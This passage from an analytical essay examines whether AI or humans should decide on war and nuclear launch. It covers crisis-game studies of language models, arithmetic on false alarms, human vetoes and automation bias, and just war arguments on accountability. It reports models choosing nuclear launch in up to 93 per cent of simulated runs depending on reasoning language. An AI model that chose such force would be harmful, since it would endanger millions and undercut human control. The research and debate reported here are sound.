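The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. In a further experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6's country was already winning, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and in 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral consequences and millions of lives, though nothing in the prompt did. Touchent suggests that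 Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the experience of being bombed, may have influenced the models, but their training data is secret.

Telling the model to reason in English also raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. If an instruction unrelated to war can more than double the rate, it makes little sense to call a model calm or aggressive without describing its setup. A leader's mood can also change a decision, but officials who have worked with him for years have some idea of what to expect.

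### People and models at the same task

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares current models with people, using four simulations that instructors had already run with graduate students at American universities. Three were about international tensions over the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a government or organisation and chose economic, security and political actions from short lists. The researchers gave the same material to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus.

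In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about the same as guessing. The lists had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

Solopova and colleagues think the models diverged because they adapted their strategies differently as the crises developed. Another possible reason is that the models had less information. The published prompt required each model to choose for every country in both rounds at once, whereas the students heard and discussed the results of the first round before making their second choices.

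Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so neither group was clearly calmer. The models usually explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, whereas many of the explanations in Payne's tournament did not. The comparison is limited because the human participants were students rather than heads of state, and none of these simulations was about whether to launch nuclear weapons.

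The most useful experiment would put experienced officials and current models through the same nuclear crisis, with the same information, options and time limit, but none of these studies does so. The experts in the Taiwan Strait game faced models that are now obsolete, and the students faced recent models in milder crises. Developers have also released newer models than any named here, and no crisis-game tests of them have turned up in research papers on the subject, though governments and companies may have run some privately.

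Jensen and colleagues recommend putting their benchmark's questions to experts, but warn that even experts can disagree starkly, so a fair comparison would need many of them. That comparison would show whether people or models choose force more often. To learn which group wrongly chooses force more often, researchers would also need scenarios with a known answer, such as a warning that the designers have made either true or false. They could then count the false alarms each group acted on and the real attacks it dismissed.

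## When a human check lowers the risk: a calculation

Until somebody runs that experiment, simple arithmetic can show when a human check would make war less likely. The inputs are illustrative, except where they come from a named source.

### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a country faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of nuclear attack each year, and its warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks. Each year there is also a 10 per cent chance of a serious false alarm, meaning one convincing enough for leaders to consider firing back. The yearly chance of a true alarm is 0.0001 × 0.99, or 0.000099, so false alarms are about 1,000 times as common. When the alarm sounds, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that missiles are coming.

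Many people would say 99 per cent because the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, but that answer ignores how rare attacks are. This mistake is called base-rate neglect. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) illustrates it with the search for extraterrestrial life. If ten of a million radio signals are artificial, and a detector classifies 99.9 per cent of each kind correctly, it will flag about ten artificial signals and 1,000 natural ones. A flagged signal therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being artificial.

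An officer who disbelieves an alarm may therefore be reasoning well, even if she can find nothing wrong with the equipment. She should revise her estimate as evidence arrives, as *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) recommends to intelligence analysts. Suppose the alarm came from satellites, and radar would confirm 99 per cent of real attacks but only 1 per cent of the satellites' false alarms. If the radar confirms the attack, the chance that it is real rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11. If the radar shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000.

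A political crisis changes the starting figure for the chance of an attack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled how false alarms could lead the United States or Russia to launch, and assumed that a crisis between them would last 13 to 30 days. Say the chance of an attack during a month-long crisis is 1 in 100, and the chance of a false alarm is about 0.8 per cent, a twelfth of the yearly 10 per cent. An alarm then has about a 55 per cent chance of being real, even though the machine and the picture on the screen are the same as before.

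That assumes the false alarm rate stays the same, but it may rise. Barrett and colleagues assume that leaders normally wait for both satellites and radar to indicate an attack, but accept either one in a crisis to save time. If this raised the chance of a false alarm during the month to 5 per cent, only about one alarm in six would be real.

*Out of the Loop Again* reports a hope that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks in early warning. But even if AI cut the yearly chance of a false alarm from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, only about 1 in 100 peacetime alarms would be real. Firing at once on those odds would make sense only if waiting for a real attack to land did about 100 times as much harm as firing by mistake. That is hard to believe for a country whose submarines could retaliate after the attack.

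### When the checker follows the machine

Now suppose that no missile can launch until an officer approves the response. When she checks the evidence independently, she approves 5 per cent of false alarms. But with probability *q*, she approves whatever the machine reports without checking. The share of false alarms that she approves is *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.05.

| Chance that she simply follows the machine (*q*) | False alarms she approves | Chance of a mistaken attack each year |
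|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 0.5 | 52.5 per cent | 5.25 per cent |
| 0.9 | 90.5 per cent | 9.05 per cent |
| 1 (the same as having no officer) | 100 per cent | 10 per cent |

An officer who always checks cuts the risk of a mistaken attack by a factor of twenty, while one who checks half the time cuts it by slightly less than half. Either result is plausible, because people in the experiments described earlier followed wrong or random advice between about 8 and 67 per cent of the time.

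A better machine can leave the country no safer. Suppose AI cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent a year, but the officer, impressed by its record, checks only half the time. The chance of a mistaken attack is then 1 per cent × 52.5 per cent, or 0.525 per cent a year, slightly more than with the old machine and an officer who always checked. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) draws on seven clinical case studies to describe a similar problem in medicine, a "dominance trap" in which an algorithm's large advantage over people can discourage them from correcting it.

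The officer will also reject some real warnings. Suppose she rejects 10 per cent of those she checks. In peacetime she prevents about 9,600 mistaken attacks for every real warning she rejects, so she is worth having unless rejecting a real warning is more than about 9,600 times as bad as attacking by mistake. In the month-long crisis, with the false alarm rate unchanged, the figure is only about eight. If she follows the machine more often, she rejects fewer false alarms and fewer real warnings in the same proportion, which makes her less useful but not harmful. Training her to defer less may not make her better at recognising real warnings, since Kahn and colleagues warn that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion.

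Common-cause error has much the same effect as deference. Suppose that in 20 per cent of false alarms the same bad data mislead both the machine and the officer, however carefully she checks. She approves all of those and 5 per cent of the rest, or 24 per cent of all false alarms (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05). If she also follows the machine half the time, she approves 62 per cent. More diligence can bring the 62 per cent down to 24, but to go lower she would need evidence from a different source.

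It can be hard to tell whether two sources are independent. In November 1961 the Strategic Air Command lost several supposedly independent telephone and telegraph links to NORAD at the same moment. This looked like the start of an attack, and bomber crews started their engines. All the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crew of a bomber already flying near the warning radar in Greenland radioed the radar station and reported that nothing had happened.

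### Informed and random refusal

An officer who refuses half of all alarms at random blocks real and false ones equally, so an alarm she approves is still real only about once in 1,000 times. If she instead rejects 95 per cent of false alarms and 10 per cent of real ones, an alarm she approves is real about once in 57 times. The unpredictability that some defenders of human control value in people therefore does not make an approved alarm more likely to be real.

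An officer who refuses on a whim would have to refuse 95 per cent of real alarms to stop 95 per cent of false ones. An attacker who knew this would face a 5 per cent chance of retaliation, below the roughly 9 per cent needed to deter it in the earlier example. The informed officer stops just as many false alarms, but the attacker still faces a 90 per cent chance of retaliation.

Deterrence aside, refusing alarms at random is never the best policy. If refusing half of them reduces the expected harm, refusing all of them reduces it twice as much, and if refusing half increases the harm, she should refuse none.

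Pity and fear, like a whim, can stop an officer from attacking whether the alarm is true or false. An officer who cannot bear to kill millions of people feels much the same in either case, so her reluctance does not help her tell which it is. It still prevents mistaken attacks, which matters a good deal in peacetime, when nearly every alarm is false.

Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with formulas, gave an example of a refusal based on knowledge that the machine lacks. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Campagner and colleagues use "broken leg" for cases in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. They describe such cases as relatively uncommon, so an officer who treats every hunch as one will refuse almost at random.

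### Who may start a war

Reviewing an alarm is a narrow task, and leaders also start wars that no machine has recommended. The effect of a human check therefore depends on what else people are allowed to do.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), compares organisations in which either of two people can approve a project with organisations in which both must. If each person independently approves a given kind of project with probability *p*, the project goes ahead with probability *p*(2 − *p*) under the first rule and *p*² under the second. Requiring both approvals blocks more bad projects, but also more good ones.

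Their method can also be applied to the decision to go to war, with a machine making one of the judgements. Suppose there are 1,100 disputes and force is justified in 100 of them. The machine recommends force in 90 of those 100 and, wrongly, in 50 of the other 1,000. People recommend it in 80 of the 100 and, wrongly, in 100 of the other 1,000. Suppose also, for now, that the machine and the people make their mistakes independently.

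| Rule | Wrongful wars | Justified uses of force missed |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides alone | 50 | 10 |
| People decide alone | 100 | 20 |
| Either may start a war | 145 | 2 |
| People may veto the machine, and may also start wars without it | 100 | 20 |
| Both must agree | 5 | 28 |

The human veto stops 45 of the 50 wrongful wars that the machine would have started. It doesn't stop the 100 that people start themselves, which include the other 5, so the total is still 100, the same as with no machine. If the machine could veto people's wars but not start its own, the total would fall to 5, because a war would need both people and the machine to agree.

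Compared with letting people decide alone, the machine's veto prevents 95 wrongful wars but also blocks 8 justified uses of force. It is worth having unless blocking a justified use of force does more than about twelve times as much harm as a wrongful war. Compared with letting the machine decide alone, a human veto prevents 45 wrongful wars but blocks 18 justified uses of force, which lowers that threshold to 2.5 times. The machine's veto looks better because the example assumes that people are twice as prone to error as the machine, which nobody has shown to be true of decisions about war.

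Sah and Stiglitz offer a simple way to choose between the two rules: look only at the cases where the judges disagree. Here they disagree in 166 cases, and force would be wrong in 140 of them. If going ahead in all 166 would do more harm than good, both judges should have to agree. Similarly, Campagner and colleagues say that requiring both doctor and algorithm to confirm a disease may work better when the disease is rare, while accepting a diagnosis from either may work better when it is common. A warship under missile attack may reasonably fire on either judgement, but that doesn't justify starting a major war on only one.

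All of this depends on independent mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for how often a person and a machine are wrong together:

*e*ₕ*e*ₘ + ρ√(*e*ₕ(1 − *e*ₕ)*e*ₘ(1 − *e*ₘ))

Here *e*ₕ and *e*ₘ are the error rates of the person and the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the 1,000 disputes where force is wrong, the person's error rate is 0.1 and the machine's is 0.05. With no correlation the result is 0.005, which gives the 5 wrongful wars in the table. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.038, or 38 wrongful wars. If a leader's engineers built the machine on his assumptions, the correlation could easily be that high, and the machine's veto would then protect the country much less.

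Guo and colleagues also argue that above a certain correlation between two judges, no way of combining their answers and confidence beats the better judge alone. Their formula for that limit is exact only when both judges do little better than guessing, and they count a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A veto can still prevent wrongful wars above that limit, but it also causes more misses.

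More reviewers can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose four officers work in two pairs, and a response goes ahead if both members of either pair approve. If each officer approves 90 per cent of justified responses and 10 per cent of unjustified ones, the four together approve about 96 per cent of justified responses and 2 per cent of unjustified ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that with enough layers of this kind an organisation could screen almost perfectly, provided its members do better than chance. But every layer takes time, which a president with six minutes to decide may not have.

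### When safeguards make things worse

Adding reviewers can also make an accident more likely. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Scott Sagan warns that efforts to improve security can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints the three reasons he gives.

The first is that a safeguard can itself cause a common-cause error. Sagan gives the example of an aircraft on which 40 per cent of engine failures destroy all the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose each engine has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a flight. A plane with one engine loses all power on 1 per cent of flights, and a second engine reduces this to 0.8 per cent. A third raises it to 1.2 per cent, because it adds another engine that could destroy the rest, and two engines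 were already very unlikely to fail separately on the same flight.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The false alarms of June 1980 also began with a safety measure, because the faulty chip corrupted messages that were sent to test the lines.

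Sagan's second reason is shirking, which happens when people take less care because they expect somebody else to catch mistakes. Suppose one officer working alone approves 5 per cent of false alarms. Two equally careful officers who must both approve will let through 0.25 per cent. But if each relaxes and approves 25 per cent, the pair will let through 6.25 per cent, which is worse than one careful officer working alone.

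The benefit of adding people depends heavily on how much they shirk as a result. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) examined Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and every extra guard takes 15 percentage points off each guard's effectiveness. With six guards, each one's effectiveness falls to zero. Bunn assumed instead that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, five guards then succeed about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent on Sagan's assumption. Bunn points out that there are no public data to establish which assumption is closer to the truth.

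The third reason is overcompensation, or taking greater risks because a safeguard exists. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. Managers who worried that cold weather might stop a rubber seal from working were reassured by a second seal behind it, but the cold disabled both. A commander who trusts his officers to catch false alarms might likewise set the warning system to react to weaker signals. If this doubled the yearly chance of a false alarm to 20 per cent, and the officers followed the machine half the time, the chance of a mistaken attack would be 10.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under the old settings with no officers.

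*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated all three mechanisms in a simple security system. The results supported Sagan on common-cause error and shirking, but overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. Such a simulation can show that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but not how often real safeguards backfire.

Dulac and colleagues add that extra safeguards are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and that removing the hazard usually works better. For example, if the United States and Russia both kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to find out that a warning was false, even without extra reviewers. In Barrett and colleagues' model, this cuts the median estimate of the yearly risk of inadvertent nuclear war from 0.9 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

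### What nobody has measured

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, objects to calculations that treat people and software as parts that fail at random. She describes a Navy pilot who followed instructions to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's way, so the software fired a live one instead. The pilot and the software both did what they were supposed to do, so no failure rate for either would have predicted the result.

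Her objection applies to the officer who wrongly approves 5 per cent of false alarms. That average could arise in two ways. Each officer might independently have a 5 per cent chance of being fooled by any false alarm, in which case a second officer would help a great deal. Or one false alarm in twenty might be convincing enough to fool every officer, in which case more officers would not help.

The available data leave the yearly risk very uncertain. Barrett and colleagues' 90 per cent range runs from 0.02 per cent to 7 per cent. They had no case of a leader launching on a false alarm, so they first treated every possible value for the probability of a launch as equally likely, then adjusted for the occasions on which nobody had launched. With this method, after ten serious alarms without a launch, the average estimate of the chance of a launch at the next one is still 1 in 12, mostly because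 ten is a small number. RAND, a research organisation, has reported that the United States does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk. Hellman says in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that a thorough assessment of nuclear deterrence still requires significant research.

Several of the quantities that decide whether a human check helps have no published measurement:

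- the chance of an attack in a given year, or during a crisis
- how often officers facing a live warning approve it without checking
- how often they would reject a warning of a real attack
- how often one fault misleads both the officer and the machine
- how often leaders and machines wrongly favour war, and whether they do so in the same disputes

Experiments and exercises could narrow down some of these, but they could not settle how many missed attacks are as bad as one wrongful war, because that depends partly on how a government weighs its own citizens' lives against other people's.

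## Does it matter who decides, apart from how well?

How a government weighs its own citizens' lives against other people's is a moral question, so some objections to letting a machine decide may not concern its error rate. In the invented example of 1,100 disputes, the machine deciding alone started 50 wrongful wars, compared with 100 for people deciding alone, and missed 10 justified uses of force, compared with 20. If those figures were true of a real machine and real governments, anyone who still wanted people to decide would need an argument that does not depend on accuracy.

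### What counts as success

The just war tradition, a centuries-old body of argument about when war is morally permissible, sets several conditions. A state must have a just cause, such as self-defence. War must be a last resort, and its harm must not outweigh the good it is meant to achieve. The state must also have a reasonable prospect of success, because starting a hopeless war kills people for nothing, even if the cause is good.

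Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, thinks the condition about success is less suited to software than it seems, even though it asks for a probability. Nobody can estimate the chance of success without first defining success, and the definition differs from war to war. Ukraine might define it as retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Even if forecasts of 5, 20 and 90 per cent for these outcomes were all correct, Ukrainians would still have to choose which outcome mattered.

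In 2011 a NATO-led coalition intervened in Libya against Muammar Gaddafi. Renic says the military result was never in doubt and software would surely have predicted a quick victory. Gaddafi's government fell, but the country fragmented politically, and slave markets later appeared on its coast. Renic thinks leaders should ask whether a war will bring a just peace. Answering that requires moral and political judgements about what such a peace would look like and what losses it would justify.

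Libya shows that an accurate answer to the wrong question is of little use. If ministers had asked how likely Libya was to have a working government five years later, a good forecast might have changed their minds. The case therefore supports leaving the choice of aims to people, but it offers little evidence about who should make the estimates.

Renic's other main example is Vietnam. American officials believed the war would follow a formula, relied on statistics that were often wrong or irrelevant, and measured progress by counting enemy dead. They underestimated North Vietnam's will to fight and gave too little weight to the country's history and culture. Renic says no technology could have turned the defeat into a victory, and that the United States needed more modest aims and more concern for the rights of the Vietnamese.

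This example depends more on accuracy than the Libya example does. Underestimating an enemy is a forecasting error, and a machine that judged wars better would presumably make fewer such errors. The officials who counted bodies were also people, like the Pentagon policymakers in Weizenbaum's book, but software that handles only measured quantities could make the habit of relying on such counts worse.

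### The sense of tragedy

Renic also worries about how relying on prediction affects leaders. He wants them to have a "tragic sensibility", an awareness that foresight is limited, that uncertainty never goes away and that unchecked ambition is dangerous. A percentage presented with confidence may weaken that awareness and make war look like a problem with a solution. Erskine describes a similar danger, which she calls "predicted permissibility", in the policy report on AI and the resort to force. If a system calculates an 85 per cent chance that talks will fail, a government may conclude that war is now its last resort, although the figure is an estimate and other options remain.

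Renic expects AI to influence decisions about limited strikes more than decisions to start full-scale wars. With limited strikes, he fears action bias, the tendency to act when doing nothing would be better. Goalkeepers show this bias when they dive for penalties they could have saved by standing still. Similarly, an official with a list of recommended strikes on her screen may feel that she ought to approve some of them.

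He concedes, however, that the human record is "dismal", even in wars of self-defence and humanitarian interventions, and that software without grudges might help leaders reject wars they cannot win.

That concession weakens his argument, because it suggests that many leaders had little sense of tragedy to lose. Renic also offers no test of whether prediction makes leaders less restrained. It could make them more restrained, since a leader sure of a quick victory might hesitate if the forecast gave him a 40 per cent chance. And if relying on the machine halved the number of wrongful wars, the harm to leaders' characters would matter mostly in the decisions they still made themselves.

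### Someone to answer for the war

Traditional lists of just war conditions also include legitimate authority, which does concern who decides. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held that only a sovereign could wage a just war. This condition does not clearly exclude machines, because a parliament could pass a law delegating the decision to one. But a machine cannot lose an election, stand trial or go to prison if the war turns out to be wrong.

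Even a very accurate machine will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a system puts the chance of an invasion by a neighbouring country at 90 per cent, the president attacks first, and investigators later find that the neighbour had planned only a military exercise. The president says she followed the best advice available. The minister who bought the system says it passed every test, and the engineers say they never recommended a war. Each has a plausible excuse, and nobody is held responsible for the deaths.

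Erskine describes a risk of misplaced responsibility, in which leaders come to believe that an AI system has taken over a duty that is still theirs. She wants governments to state explicitly that the leaders and legislatures that decide on war remain fully responsible for the decision, even when software advises them. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* warns that as AI systems grow more complex, it becomes harder to tell who is responsible. It compares "AI" to "the market" or "bureaucracy", terms for large groups of people who are hard to hold to account.

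If Erskine is right, leaders who take a machine's advice remain fully responsible and only gain a better excuse. Even without such advice, American and British leaders could blame their intelligence agencies after the 2003 invasion of Iraq for the claim that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. A country can refuse such excuses and require whoever approves a war to defend it as their own judgement. A leader who followed good advice and was unlucky need not be punished, but would still have to explain the decision, just as a surgeon whose patient dies has to explain what she did even if she did nothing wrong.

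Automated self-defence is harder, because nobody approves the particular response. *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025) proposes identifying people around the system to bear the responsibility that it cannot. The obvious candidate is the minister who ordered the military to switch it on. The state may be legally responsible too. Ashley Deeks, writing in Erskine's report, thinks an attack caused by a machine's error would probably break international law unless the state had made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake. A very accurate system might cause fewer mistaken attacks, but because relying on it would look more reasonable, a larger share of those attacks might leave nobody legally at fault.

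Other countries may also care who made the decision. Deeks suggests that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, and the Just Security article raises the possibility that a rival would retaliate mainly to punish a state for letting a machine make lethal decisions. This is a good reason for caution even when people and machines are equally accurate, but it depends on attitudes that may change as people get used to automation.

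### Giving reasons

Governments that go to war also have to justify the decision to their citizens and to other states. Erskine and Miller point out that a state relying on an opaque system may be unable to explain its decision, or even to understand it fully. If a government can say only that the system recommended war, voters and allies have no reasoning to assess.

An opaque decision can still be justified. Governments cite secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they do. But no system has a record like that for decisions about starting wars, so a government that cannot give reasons for a war has no other way to justify it. If a machine somehow acquired a long and convincing record, reasons would matter less, but they would still matter because the record would not show whether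 the aims of a particular war were worth its victims' lives.

### Accountability without a full record

Inquiries into past wars rely heavily on documents. The Truman Presidential Library holds more than 500 documents about the decision to bomb Hiroshima. An AI system leaves no comparable human-readable record of how it reached a conclusion. Many researchers have responded by trying to make AI explainable. Logan, in *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war*, proposes learning from courts, which must often hold people responsible without knowing exactly what happened.

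Logan's model is the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried people for war crimes committed in the 1990s. Its judges had to assess DNA analysis and satellite images, although they were not experts in either. She identifies three practices that helped them.

- **Corroboration** means checking evidence against other, different evidence. In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, forensic findings from mass graves supported what survivors of the executions had said.
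- **Contestability** means letting opponents challenge the evidence. In the Popović case, the defence called its own experts to attack the DNA matching, and the judges found that the challenge made the prosecution's analysis look more reliable.
- **Authentication** means establishing where evidence came from and whether anyone has altered it. For AI, this would include tracing the data that developers used to train the system.

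An inquiry into the president's mistaken attack could use all three, asking whether satellite images or intercepted messages had supported the forecast of an invasion, whether anyone had been free to dispute it, and whether the government knew where the system's data came from. If the president had attacked without any of these, the inquiry could hold her responsible even if nobody discovered why the system produced the figure of 90 per cent.

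Logan's proposal is useful because it needs no technical breakthrough, but one of her own examples shows its limits. The United States gave the tribunal aerial images of suspected mass graves on condition that nobody discussed in court how it had obtained them. The judges treated the images as authentic because of their source, which left the defence little to challenge. Logan recognises that technology companies could similarly obstruct an inquiry by claiming trade secrets. Corroboration also fails if the same false data misled every source. Courts can compel witnesses and jail the guilty, but leaders of powerful states seldom face a court over their decision to go to war.

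### Whether states would still learn

Toni Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis look at what happens after a bad war. In *‘Borgs in the Org’ and the Decision to Wage War* (2025), named after the part-machine aliens of *Star Trek*, they argue that a state can learn as an institution by examining what it did and changing its rules, procedures or culture, so that it acts differently even after the people involved have left.

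Their example is Britain's inquiry into the Iraq War, led by John Chilcot. The government announced it in 2009, after widespread condemnation of the invasion. Chilcot reported in 2016 that Britain had joined the war before exhausting peaceful options and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. The government then reviewed how it handled advice and made decisions about national security.

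Erskine and Davis expect AI to make such learning harder. They imagine many systems contributing at many stages, so that no one could simply remove an adviser who had given bad advice. New systems would disrupt established routines for deliberation and review, and their opacity would partly hide how a decision was reached. An inquiry might then be unable to establish what had gone wrong or what to change. The state would respond less to criticism from other countries and so be less likely to respect international limits on war.

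They present this as a starting point for research, and no state has yet used AI in this way for long enough to test it. Software could even help an inquiry. Investigators can't rerun a cabinet meeting from 2003, but they could give a stored model the same information again, change one item and see whether its advice changed. This would work only if the government had kept the model and its inputs. Some models also give different answers to the same question, so a change in advice might not be due to the changed item.

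The argument is strongest where moral standards change. Governments before the First World War often treated conquest as a normal aim of policy. A machine that applied their standards perfectly would misjudge many wars by today's standards. If a state simply followed such a machine, its standards would change only when somebody changed the machine's, so people would still need to be able to hear criticism and act on it. But they could do that by revising the machine between wars, without making each decision themselves.

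### The cost of insisting on a human decision

The strongest objection to all these arguments is that a worse decision-maker gets more people killed. In the invented example, letting people decide alone causes 50 more wrongful wars than letting the machine decide alone. If each war kills 10,000 people, that is 500,000 more deaths. It would be hard to tell the victims' families that those deaths were acceptable because a person had made the decision and could answer for it.

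Some opponents of autonomous weapons would argue that a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity, regardless of how many people die. This argument is less convincing for decisions to start wars. A leader who orders an invasion does not consider each person who will die in it, and usually does not know who they will be. It is difficult to see why someone killed in a war started by mistake has received more respect if a president started it than if a machine did.

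Accountability, public reasons and the ability to learn have value, so they could justify accepting slightly worse decisions. If people caused 51 wrongful wars and the machine 50, many would reasonably prefer that people decide. They could not easily justify that preference if people caused 50 more wrongful wars than the machine. But nobody has shown that any machine has such an advantage. Until someone does, insisting on a human decision is not known to cause more deaths, and these arguments are stronger than they would be against a machine with a proven record.

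The objection is also weaker against a duty to decide than it first appears, because such a duty does not permit leaders to ignore good advice. A judge cannot hand a verdict over to a laboratory, but she does her job badly if she disregards a reliable DNA test. Similarly, a leader might have to decide what a war is for, whose lives count and how much risk to accept, while taking the best available forecasts seriously. If she rejected one, she would owe people a reason, such as a fact that the system did not have. Donald Trump fulfilled the duty to decide when he ordered the attack on Iran, but he failed to take good advice if the reports of the White House meetings are accurate.

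The two duties can still conflict. A leader may hear an excellent forecast, have no good reason to doubt it and start the war anyway. Requiring both the leader and the machine to agree would prevent that, but in the invented example this rule also blocked 18 justified uses of force that the machine alone would have allowed. Force could have protected people from an invasion or a massacre in those cases, so requiring human consent can also lead to deaths.

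### Whether irrationality has value in itself

None of these arguments treats irrationality as valuable, in any of the four senses set out at the beginning. The tragic sensibility Renic describes is an accurate view of how little anyone can foresee, so a leader who has it is less biased. A leader who must answer for a war needs reasons for it, and anger or a whim is a poor reason. Logan wants better evidence, and Erskine and Davis want states to correct their mistakes. In a 1983 statement that Renic quotes, the American Catholic bishops said that the test of success existed to prevent an "irrational resort to force or hopeless resistance".

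As one exception, the bishops accepted that defending key values against great odds may sometimes be right, though it can look irrational. A small country that fights an invader it cannot defeat would fail a test based on the probability of victory. But if its people would rather resist and lose than submit, fighting serves what they care about most. A machine could advise them to fight if they had told it about this preference, but they would have to decide for themselves that resistance was worth dying for.

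The principle of self-government comes closer to protecting irrational choices. People generally have a right to run their own lives even when an expert would do it better, and one might claim the same right for nations. That right would protect a nation's freedom to make bad choices, though the choices would still be bad. It is a weak defence of a leader who starts an unwise war, because most of the people who suffer from the mistake did not make the decision, and many of them live in the country under attack and had no vote.

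## Designs for military decision systems, and what states have promised

People in other countries cannot vote on how a nuclear-armed state makes its decisions, but they can hold its government to its promises. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea.

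### The promises

The United States made an unusually detailed promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to "maintain a human 'in the loop'" at every step essential to advising the president on whether to start or stop using nuclear weapons, or to carrying out the president's decision. Erskine and Miller note that the Department of Defense repeated this commitment word for word in its 2024 nuclear planning guidance.

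Also in 2022, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to "maintain human control" of nuclear decisions. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control.

Two months earlier, 61 states had supported a Blueprint for Action at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul. The Blueprint, which is not legally binding, calls for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

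The US Congress put a related principle into law in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy covers the steps between an order and a launch more clearly than it covers the advice a president receives before giving the order.

Governments probably gave up little by making these promises. Erskine and Miller find hardly any interest anywhere in handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, so governments were mostly ruling out something they did not want to do. The promises are also hard to verify, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether a general read the evidence before approving a launch.

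Those who set voluntary limits can also drop them when they become inconvenient, as some technology companies have done. Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons and removed the promise in February 2025. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 but kept a ban on using its models to develop or operate weapons.

### What the promises leave open

An officer who approved every alarm without checking it would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, but the risk of a mistaken attack would be the same as if she were not there. Even the Soviet Perimeter system would have satisfied that promise, if Podvig is right that officers in the bunker made the final decision.

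The American and Seoul texts cover the information behind a decision as well as the launch itself, which is an improvement on promises that mention only the decision. But they don't specify what a person must do with that information. If a language model condenses 10,000 intelligence reports into one page, and an analyst reads the page and sends it to the president, the analyst has helped inform the president without knowing what the model left out.

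Erskine and Miller doubt that leaders will always understand how such a page came about, and question whether there will be only one loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate badly. If each uses its own AI, the president could receive conflicting assessments in a crisis. He could also receive a single compromise assessment that hides the conflict, which might be worse because he would not know to ask about it.

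The promises of human control apply only to nuclear weapons, so a government could let software order a conventional invasion without breaking them. International talks on other military uses of AI have mostly dealt with weapons and the conduct of war. In 2023, 51 countries signed a Political Declaration on military AI, but its commitment to legal reviews refers to the law on how armies fight, which does not govern whether they may start fighting. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) add in *Integrators at war* that such documents describe the results governments want without explaining how to achieve them.

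Erskine and Miller give several reasons for the gap. Software that advises a cabinet does not look like a weapon and may have civilian uses. Cabinets discuss war in secret, and governments dislike outside limits on how they do it. The direct use of AI in these decisions is still a prediction, so negotiators can easily overlook it.

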